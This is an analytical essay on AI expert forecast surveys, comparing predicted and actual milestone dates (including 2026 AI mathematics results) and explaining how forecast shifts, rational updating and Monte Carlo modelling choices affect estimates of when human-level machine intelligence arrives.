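*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) lists AI advances from 2026. In May, a language model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI announced ten AI-generated advances in mathematics and computer science. In September, an AI-generated solution appeared for the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to other open problems.

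Mathematicians outside OpenAI still need to confirm the Navier–Stokes proof. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, dates the announcement to September 8 and reports that as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem, using many millions of dollars' worth of computing. Klainerman, a mathematician, writes that the importance of the announced breakthroughs depends first on whether the proofs are correct. He says many of the claimed results are correct, but doesn't say that Navier–Stokes is one of them.

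The unsolved-problem milestone lists the Millennium problems only as examples, so the May 2026 disproof of the Erdős conjecture, which dates from 1946, arguably counts. The main doubt is whether the model worked "without more input from humans", as the milestone requires. If people chose the approach or steered the search, the result doesn't qualify.

Grace and colleagues haven't published a 10% year for this milestone. If respondents' combined curve gave the same chance in every year, with a 50% point 27 years away, it would reach 10% in late 2027, and the chance of arrival by September 2026 would have been about 7%. So the milestone probably arrived not long before its 10% year. The 2023 respondents thought it unlikely, but not impossible, that AI would solve such a problem within three years.

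The theorem milestone is harder to judge. Hundreds of results in a single release might count as routine, but the wording requires the system to come up with its own theorems, and people posed the Erdős conjecture and the Millennium problems. Klainerman argues that solving hard problems doesn't show that AI can invent new concepts and theories. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal (the best-known prize in mathematics) in 2026, predicted that July that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and would propose conjectures and definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls such predictions irresponsible. If AI did meet the theorem milestone in October 2026, it came 33 years before the 2016 respondents' 50% year but in the same year as their median 10% year, so it would not be a miss by the 10% test.

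Of the 2016 milestones, the Putnam competition is probably the clearest case of one arriving earlier than respondents expected. A system that can settle a conjecture after eighty years of human effort could almost certainly match the best undergraduates on problems with known solutions. This is an inference from research results rather than an exam score, and a timed contest tests somewhat different skills. If the inference is right, the task was feasible by May 2026 at the latest, about five years before the year by which respondents gave it a 10% chance.

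### Twelve milestones compared

The table lists forecasts and outcomes for twelve milestones. "By 2028" and "by 2033" mean that the 50% year was no later than the year given. The table omits the 2022 survey because Grace and colleagues show most of its dates only as points on a chart.

| Milestone, with wording shortened | 10% year, 2016 | 50% year, 2016 | 50% year, 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
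| Write simple Python code from a specification and examples | 2019 | 2024 | by 2028 | Met by February 2023 (Levermore) |
| Write a history essay that gets high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | 2018 | 2026 | by 2028 | Not met in February 2023, probably met soon after |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical human | 2021 | 2024 | by 2028 | Met by February 2023 (Levermore) |
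| Explain a machine's moves in any game it plays well | 2021 | 2026 | by 2033 | Met by February 2023 (Levermore), but disputable |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from a video of the screen | 2018 | 2022 | by 2028 | Not met by February 2023 (Levermore) |
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2018 | 2019 | by 2028 | Not met by February 2023 (Levermore) |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | 2018 | 2022 | by 2033 | Not met by February 2023 (Levermore) |
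| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2031 | 2050 | by 2033 | Probably feasible by May 2026, inferred from research results |
| Routinely pose and prove publishable theorems | 2026 | 2059 | 2045 | Disputed in October 2026 (Klainerman) |
| Solve a long-standing open problem | – | – | 2050 | Arguably met in May 2026 (Brandenberger and colleagues); Navier–Stokes claimed in September 2026 |
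| Build a website that handles payments | – | – | by 2028 | Not yet scored |
| Download and fine-tune a language model | – | – | by 2028 | Not yet scored |

The assessments of games and laundry date from February 2023, so some may have changed. Even if a robot has since learned to fold laundry as fast as a store employee, it did so after the year by which respondents had given this a 50% chance of happening.

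Coding agents have improved enough since 2023 that the last two tasks in the table may well be feasible already. The fine-tuning task is fairly undemanding, since the new model only has to do better on one benchmark chosen in advance. For the payment site, someone has to judge whether the system has handled payments securely. If the 50% point for either task was five years away, the 10% point could lie anywhere from mid-2024 to early 2026, depending on the shape of the forecast curve. An arrival in 2025 could therefore be either a forecasting error or an early result consistent with the forecast.

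So far, no more of the 2016 tasks have arrived early than the forecasts implied. About three were expected to be met before the year by which respondents gave them a 10% chance. The Putnam competition probably was, and a few of the ten tasks that Levermore counted as met may have been too, because his scoring gives only the latest date by which each was met.

### What do early milestones imply about HLMI?

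If milestones are arriving early because AI is progressing faster overall than respondents thought, HLMI should come earlier too. Early arrivals in only some areas are much weaker evidence for an earlier HLMI, because HLMI requires machines to do every task, including those where progress is slow.

A rough calculation shows how little a single early milestone can settle. If progress were twice as fast as respondents thought, so that every wait was half as long, the probability of solving an open problem by September 2026 would rise from about 7% to 14% under the constant-chance curve. A confirmed solution would therefore double the odds that progress is twice as fast. But the 2016 forecast gave laundry a 51% chance of still being out of reach after five and a half years, and at double speed that chance would have been only 26%. Laundry was still out of reach then, which halves the odds again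 and almost exactly cancels the effect of the solution. These numbers are only illustrative, because the calculation mixes two survey waves and assumes that somebody tried hard to build the laundry robot. Still, any argument for faster progress based on the mathematics results has to account for the laundry result too.

The results fit better with the theory that respondents misjudged which tasks are hard. In 2023 they expected a robot to wire a new house by 2040, AI to produce publishable theorems by 2045, and HLMI by 2047. That order now looks wrong. It makes research mathematics one of the last obstacles to HLMI, so an AI that had cleared it by 2026 would have little left to do. Theorem proving may therefore never have been a good guide to how close machines are to doing everything else. The slowest tasks matter most for HLMI, and the early milestones don't show how long those will take.

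Cost is another reason for caution, because it matters for HLMI but hardly at all for the milestones. If OpenAI did spend many millions of dollars on one proof, the solution would still count towards the milestone, but a mathematician's salary would be much lower. Computing costs may fall quickly, but the milestone forecasts don't measure that.

Even if some of the proofs turn out to be wrong, the 2026 mathematics results are strong evidence against the view that the AI methods of 2023 would never produce original research-level reasoning. This weakens one argument for a late HLMI date, since someone might have held that view in 2023 and put HLMI after 2100 because of it.

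It is also unclear whether people who forecast the near future well do the same for the distant future. Levermore found some evidence that forecasting skill carries over from one topic to another, but none either way on whether it carries over from short horizons to long ones. In their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues suggested using the milestones to see which individual experts are reliable. Each person forecast only four tasks, so one person's record would be mostly luck. Comparing groups would be more informative. Someone with the raw data could compare the HLMI dates given by the half of the 2016 respondents who did best on their four tasks with those given by the other half.

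## What do the shifts imply for a model that uses the survey as an input?

A quantitative model that uses the survey as an input will give quite different results depending on the wave. In the simple simulation below, the chance of HLMI by 2036 is 22% with the 2022 wave and 33% with the 2023 wave. The choice of question matters even more, since the 2023 wave alone can give anything from 9% to 42%. A modeler's choice of one published date therefore determines much of the result. The difference between waves doesn't mean that the 2022 respondents made a mistake.

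### Does a 13-year jump show that the earlier forecast was wrong?

The shift between surveys doesn't by itself show that the forecasts were unreasonable. People should change their forecasts when they learn something, and the 2023 respondents knew things that nobody knew in 2022. But they shouldn't be able to predict which way their forecasts will move. If researchers in 2022 had expected to say 2047 a year later, they would already have had a reason to say 2047 in 2022.

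The new date was also well within the range of the old forecast. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the 2022 aggregate forecast put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 40%. The 2022 respondents therefore thought a date in the 2040s quite possible, and the 2023 respondents thought it somewhat more likely.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, worked out how much a rational forecaster should move. (Both are economists, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the paper in 2021.) They follow the probability *p* that someone gives to an event, such as HLMI by 2036, through a series of updates, and define two quantities:

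$$\text{movement} = \sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{uncertainty} = p(1-p)$$

Uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when *p* is 50%, and falls to zero when the forecaster is certain. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be growing more certain.

Suppose you toss two fair coins, one after the other. The probability that both land heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. Both cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

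In the simulation below, the chance of HLMI by 2036 rises from 22% on the 2022 wave to 33% on the 2023 wave and 39% on the 2024 wave, for a total movement of about 0.014. Uncertainty rose from 0.17 to 0.24 because the probability moved towards 50%. If this happened on many questions, it would suggest that the forecasters were not updating rationally, but one case suggests very little. Augenblick and Rabin advise using their main test only on data with a total movement of at least 3, about 200 times as much as here.

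They also give a limit for a single series of forecasts about a question that eventually gets an answer. By their formula, a series that starts at 22% should have a total movement above roughly 2.3 less than 5% of the time. Four waves allow three changes, and each can add at most 1, so researchers would have had to swing from near certainty to almost no chance and back to exceed the limit.

It is just as hard to show that respondents changed their forecasts too little. A rational forecaster's estimates can stay almost the same over time, so the one-year change in the forecast between the 2016 and 2022 surveys doesn't prove that researchers were ignoring progress.

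The published dates are even harder to judge than the probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values could come from a rational forecaster, unless we also know how uncertain that person was at each step. A run of 2061, 2060, 2047 and 2042 can't be too jumpy or too smooth in itself. (The 50% year isn't an expected value either, so the rule that changes should be unpredictable applies to it only loosely.)

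All three changes in the HLMI date were in the same direction, but this is weak evidence of a pattern. Three coin tosses all match one time in four, and the first change was only a year. The FAOL date moved later once and then earlier twice. The theorem also describes how one person's beliefs change, while each wave surveyed a new sample.

There is some evidence that forecasters in other fields revise their forecasts too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Prices on Betfair, a large betting market, came close to passing the test once Augenblick and Rabin removed very rapid changes. If AI researchers overreact like the geopolitical forecasters, that would be a reason to keep some weight on earlier waves, but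 the surveys can't show whether they do.

### What should years without HLMI do to the date?

Each year that passes without HLMI is also evidence. Under a constant yearly chance, a date of 2061 stated in 2016 becomes 2067 by 2022, so the 2022 wave's date of 2060 was in effect seven years earlier, although the stated date moved by only one. By the same reasoning, 2060 becomes 2061 for the 2023 wave and 2047 becomes 2048 for the 2024 wave. On this assumption, news about AI brought the date forward by 7, 14 and 6 years in the three waves, the same amounts by which the horizon shrank.

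The yearly chance of HLMI may not be constant. Someone who thinks HLMI is almost impossible this decade but likely in the 2050s learns very little from a year in which it doesn't arrive. The lognormal curve used below for the 2022 wave behaves like this at first, with one more year without HLMI moving its 50% year by only about two months.

Someone who is unsure of the yearly chance of reaching human-level AI should push their forecast back by more than a year for each year that passes without it. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors", one of the models that Epoch AI reviewed, works this way. It treats AI research as a series of attempts that have all failed so far, and each failure lowers the estimated chance that the next attempt will succeed.

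The simplest version is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next attempt a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures. Reaching a 50% chance of success then takes another *n* + 1 attempts. If researchers have made one attempt a year since the field began in 1956, the wait was 61 years in 2016 and 67 years in 2022. The 50% year moved from 2077 to 2089, or two years later for every year that passed. Davidson thinks Laplace's rule gives the first attempt far too high a chance. With more cautious assumptions, his model gives transformative or general AI only an 11% chance by 2050.

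A forecast can therefore drift steadily in one direction and still be rational. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who wins only if he gets through the last weeks of a campaign without a gaffe. If he has three weeks left and an even chance of a gaffe in each, his chance of winning starts at 1 in 8 and rises to 1 in 4, then 1 in 2, then certainty as each week passes without one. The rise looks predictable only because we are following the case where he makes no gaffe, and a gaffe in any week would have cut his chance to zero.

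The HLMI surveys have the same feature, because AI Impacts would have no reason to repeat the question once HLMI existed. Every wave is therefore run before HLMI arrives, and without other news the forecast date should drift later. But it has moved earlier, so the news since 2016 has probably affected researchers more than the change in dates suggests.

### What does a new wave do to a simulation?

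A Monte Carlo model draws its inputs at random from stated distributions, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose one input is the year HLMI arrives, and the user wants to know in what share of runs it arrives by 2036 because a ten-year plan depends on it.

The published curves are averages of hundreds of individual ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, the examples here replace each of them with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. Two numbers are enough to define it. If *m* is the number of years to the 50% point and *a* is the number of years to the 10% point, the chance of HLMI within *t* years is

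$$F(t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(t/m)}{\sigma}\right) \qquad\text{with}\qquad \sigma = \frac{\ln(m/a)}{1.28}$$

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard bell curve and σ measures the spread. Grace and colleagues give a 10% year of 2029 and a 50% year of 2060 for the 2022 wave, so *a* is 7, *m* is 38 and σ is about 1.32. The year 2036 was 14 years away, which gives 22%. For the 2023 wave, *a* is 4, *m* is 24, σ is about 1.40, and 2036 was 13 years away, which gives 33%.

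All the results in this table are illustrations, not AI Impacts' own figures:

| Input | Years to 50% point | σ | Chance by 2036 | Chance by 2036, given no arrival by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2022 wave | 38 | 1.32 | 22% | 19% |
| HLMI, 2023 wave | 24 | 1.40 | 33% | 28% |
| HLMI, 2023, fixed probabilities only | 17 | 1.40 (assumed) | 42% | 35% |
| HLMI, 2023, fixed years only | 34 | 1.40 (assumed) | 25% | 21% |
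| HLMI, 2024 wave | 18 | 1.40 (assumed) | 39% | 35% |
| FAOL, 2023 wave | 93 | 1.48 | 9% | 8% |

The rows marked "assumed" keep the 2023 spread and change only the horizon. The FAOL row uses the published years for a 10% chance (2037) and a 50% chance (2116).

The lognormal curves are good enough for this purpose. The 2022 curve gives HLMI a 12% chance by 2030 and 41% by 2050, against 12% and 40% in Epoch AI's review. It is much less accurate for the distant future, with a 90% year of 2228 instead of 2148. Joining the 10% and 50% points with a straight line gives 19% for the 2022 wave and 28% for the 2023 wave, so the gap between the waves doesn't depend much on the choice of curve.

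In 10,000 runs, HLMI would arrive by 2036 about 2,250 times with the 2022 wave and 3,300 times with the 2023 wave. If the plan loses the same amount each time, the expected loss rises by nearly half. Running the model more times wouldn't close the gap, because the random error with 10,000 runs is about half a percentage point and the two waves are 11 points apart.

The effect is proportionally largest for the near future. The chance of HLMI by 2030 rises from 12% to 19%, an increase of more than half, while the chance by 2100 rises only from 71% to 80%. A model of the next decade therefore depends much more on the choice of survey wave than a model of the whole century does.

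Results differ more between the two question formats, by 17 points, than between the two waves. Using FAOL instead of HLMI lowers the 2023 result from 33% to 9%. A modeler who explains the switch to the newest wave but not the choice of HLMI over FAOL therefore leaves out the more important choice.

The spread matters too. Someone who copies only "50% by 2047" from a news story has to guess the rest of the curve. If they choose a σ half as large, the chance of HLMI by 2036 falls from 33% to 19%. Adamczewski recommends giving at least two points on the curve and, where possible, never reducing the survey to a single year. A model needs at least two points because one point can't define a distribution.

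### Who uses the surveys as an input?

The clearest published example is Epoch AI's 2023 review of forecasts of transformative or general AI. It combines five model-based forecasts and, separately, five judgment-based forecasts, including the 2022 AI Impacts survey. Epoch AI took 2029, 2059 and 2148 as the survey's 10%, 50% and 90% years. It fitted a gamma curve to each forecast, as AI Impacts does for each respondent, and combined the judgment-based forecasts using a weighted geometric mean of the odds.

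Eight Epoch AI staff members weighted each source by how much they trusted it. They gave the survey an average weight of 0.08, the lowest of the five sources, with individual weights ranging from 0.01 to 0.18. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records in forecasting contests, got the highest weight, 0.40.

The survey has so little weight that a new wave hardly changes the combined judgment forecast, which gives a 57% chance by 2050. The lognormal curve for the 2023 wave gives about 53% by then, compared with 40% for the 2022 survey. Using the 2023 figure instead raises the combined forecast to about 58%, so a 13-year shift in the survey moves the result by one percentage point.

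Economists also cite the surveys. Adamczewski's list of articles that cite the 2023 results includes two from 2024, *Existential risk from transformative AI: an economic perspective* and *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. Both report only the HLMI date, though a citation doesn't show that either paper used the date in its calculations.

Other reviews use surveys as background. A summary of *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that recent surveys and forecasts generally give a 10–50% chance of transformative AI within the next 10 to 40 years. This range is too wide to use in a model. The summary also notes that many predictions assume more computing power will keep producing more capable AI. Forecasts that share an assumption can all be wrong together, so adding more of them to a model reduces the error less than adding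 independent forecasts would.

### Pooling waves, widening the range or adding a drift

A model could average several waves to deal with the shifts. Averaging the three HLMI waves in the last column of the table gives a 27% chance by 2036, compared with 35% for the 2024 wave alone. This makes sense if the waves differ mainly by chance or because different people answered, but if researchers changed their minds for good reasons, it gives weight to opinions they have since given up.

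The evidence mostly suggests that opinion really changed between 2022 and 2023, so giving the 2022 wave equal weight would make the input out of date. Pooling 2023 and 2024 is easier to justify, because the five-year difference between them is less certain to be real and AI Impacts invited authors from the same six venues both times. The average of the two waves is 31%.

Another option is to widen the distribution, on the grounds that such a volatile forecast must be overconfident. This spreads probability towards early dates as well as late ones. For the 2023 wave, raising σ by a quarter increases the chance of HLMI by 2036 from 33% to 36%. It also makes the year by which the chance reaches 10% earlier, at about 2026, which is nearly over.

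The average curve already includes both each respondent's own uncertainty and the disagreement between respondents, so widening it to cover disagreement counts it twice. The curve doesn't show how much the wording matters. Pooling the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years groups hides this effect, because the average of 42% and 25% is about 33% again. Running the model once for each group and reporting both results is more informative.

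A third approach adds a drift term, which assumes that the date will keep moving earlier at the rate seen so far. But the result depends almost entirely on where the trend starts.

| Period used for the trend | Date moves earlier by, per year | When the forecast date and the calendar would meet |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | 0.2 years | about 2040 |
| 2016 to 2024 | 2.2 years | 2030 |
| 2022 to 2024 | 7.3 years | early 2027 |

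Four waves aren't enough to determine which of these rates to use, if any. A drift term also assumes that researchers keep making the same mistake without noticing it. That's possible, but supporting it would take evidence beyond the shifts, and the early milestones don't clearly provide it.

Adding a random drift that is equally likely to go either way is more reasonable, but usually unnecessary. A current HLMI forecast already allows for news that hasn't come yet, just as the 25% in the coin example already allows for the probability soon becoming either 0% or 50%. A random drift belongs in a model of what people will believe in future, such as a model of how investors will react as expectations change, but not in a model of when HLMI will arrive.

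### Drawing respondents and dating the input

For each run, a model can pick a respondent at random and draw a date from that person's curve instead of from the average curve. The distribution of dates stays the same, but the modeler can see how much the results depend on the choice of respondent.

In Adamczewski's merged HLMI and FAOL forecast, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. If a plan would fail because of full automation by 2048, someone at the bottom of that range would consider it safe, while someone at the top would think it more likely than not to fail. A model that uses the average, about 30%, might not match the view of many respondents.

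Sampling whole respondents also keeps each person's answers together. A model of catastrophic risk, for example, needs the chance that HLMI arrives and the chance that it goes badly. Multiplying the two averages gives the right result only if people who expect HLMI soon are no more or less worried than everyone else. Grace and colleagues have published the anonymized answers, and nearly all respondents in 2023 answered a question about how good or bad HLMI would be, so a modeler could use both answers from the same person.

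Zhang and colleagues point out that a gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, even though some respondents may think HLMI will never exist. With this method, a gamma or lognormal curve therefore produces an HLMI date in every simulation run, however distant. A model that looks several centuries ahead should allow some runs without HLMI, but one that stops in 2050 doesn't need to.

Sampling individual respondents can't correct for question wording or for people who didn't answer. The poor gamma fits hardly affect the average, but they matter more when the model uses one person's curve at a time, so Adamczewski's flexible curves are safer here.

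The cheapest remedy is to date the input properly. Someone who uses the 2023 wave in October 2026 should first remove the chance that HLMI arrived between 2023 and 2026. This means using

$$P(\text{by 2036} \mid \text{not by 2026}) = \frac{F(13) - F(3)}{1 - F(3)}$$

which lowers the result from 33% to 28%. The lognormal curve also puts the 50% year at about 2050 after this correction, instead of 2047. A model that skips this step will sometimes draw an HLMI date in 2024 or 2025, which is plainly wrong.

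The label should also include more than a year. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public evidence behind dated AI forecasts up to August 12, 2026. Costa recommends that forecasters report their exact target, the version of each measure, the origin of their data and whether their sources depend on each other. He also recommends that they commit in advance to a test comparing the forecast with what happens.

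For the survey, this would mean recording the wave, question, format, averaging method and number of answers, and saving a copy of the input. The version also matters a little, since Epoch AI's review uses the older date of 2059 for the 2022 wave.

### Should a model leave the survey out?

A modeler could reasonably leave the survey out. Grace and colleagues themselves warn that the answers are not a reliable guide to the truth. If the 2023 wave can support anything from 9% to 42%, a modeler may learn little from it and end up using whichever number fits their existing opinion. Citing a survey can also make that number seem better supported than it is.

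Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' FAQ that guessing is unavoidable, because a government that rushes a technology or regulates it carefully is already betting on how large the benefits and harms will be. She accepts that trustworthy quantitative models would be better where they exist. Without them, she argues, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guess of whoever makes the decision. She also calls the forecasts rough estimates and thinks they are often a better reason for more careful analysis than for acting on the exact numbers.

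Her reply is a convincing reason to include the survey, but not to give it a large weight. A model that leaves out the survey still makes an assumption about when HLMI will arrive. A thirty-year budget that never mentions HLMI in effect gives it no chance of arriving in that time, and few of the survey's respondents would agree with that.

The alternatives aren't obviously more stable. The five explicit models in Epoch AI's review have 50% years ranging from 2052 to after 3000. The 2052 date comes from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates how much computation it would take to match what nature used to produce human intelligence. She puts this anywhere from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>52</sup> operations, depending on the comparison, and then estimates when training on that scale will become affordable. Two years later, still using the same model, she moved her own 50% year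 from 2052 to 2040, a shift almost as large as the survey's 13-year jump.

Models that extrapolate recent trends rely on little data. Of the 62 AI systems in Costa's audit, only seven had both a public estimate of the computation used in training and a measured "time horizon", the length of task that a system completes half the time. Nearly three-quarters of the measurements came from a single research programme. Those trends may still predict HLMI better than researchers' opinions do, but a modeler who uses them still has to exercise judgment.

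Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, is the most common alternative to the survey. Users can update their forecasts at any time, so a modeler doesn't have to wait 21 months for the results. Epoch AI notes that Metaculus has a strong record in general but that nobody knows how accurate its long-range AI forecasts are. The site's question is about the first general AI system, not HLMI, so its forecast date shouldn't exactly match the survey's.

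Grace and colleagues report that the Metaculus date fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. They seem to have taken the 2039 figure from Epoch AI's 2023 review, where Epoch AI dates the forecast to October 11, 2022, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Comparing it with the October 2023 survey would therefore mean comparing forecasts from before and after ChatGPT. The survey closest in time, from summer 2022, gave 2060, which is 21 years later than the Metaculus date.

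The Metaculus forecast has also moved later. In late July 2026, the site's list of questions showed October 2032 for the first general AI system, a year or so after the 2025 figure, if both refer to the same question. With a constant yearly chance of arrival, another year without such a system would move the date by about that much, so the shift doesn't have to mean that forecasters became more pessimistic about AI. A modeler who replaces the survey with Metaculus still has to record the date of the forecast, check the question's wording, and rerun the model when the number changes.
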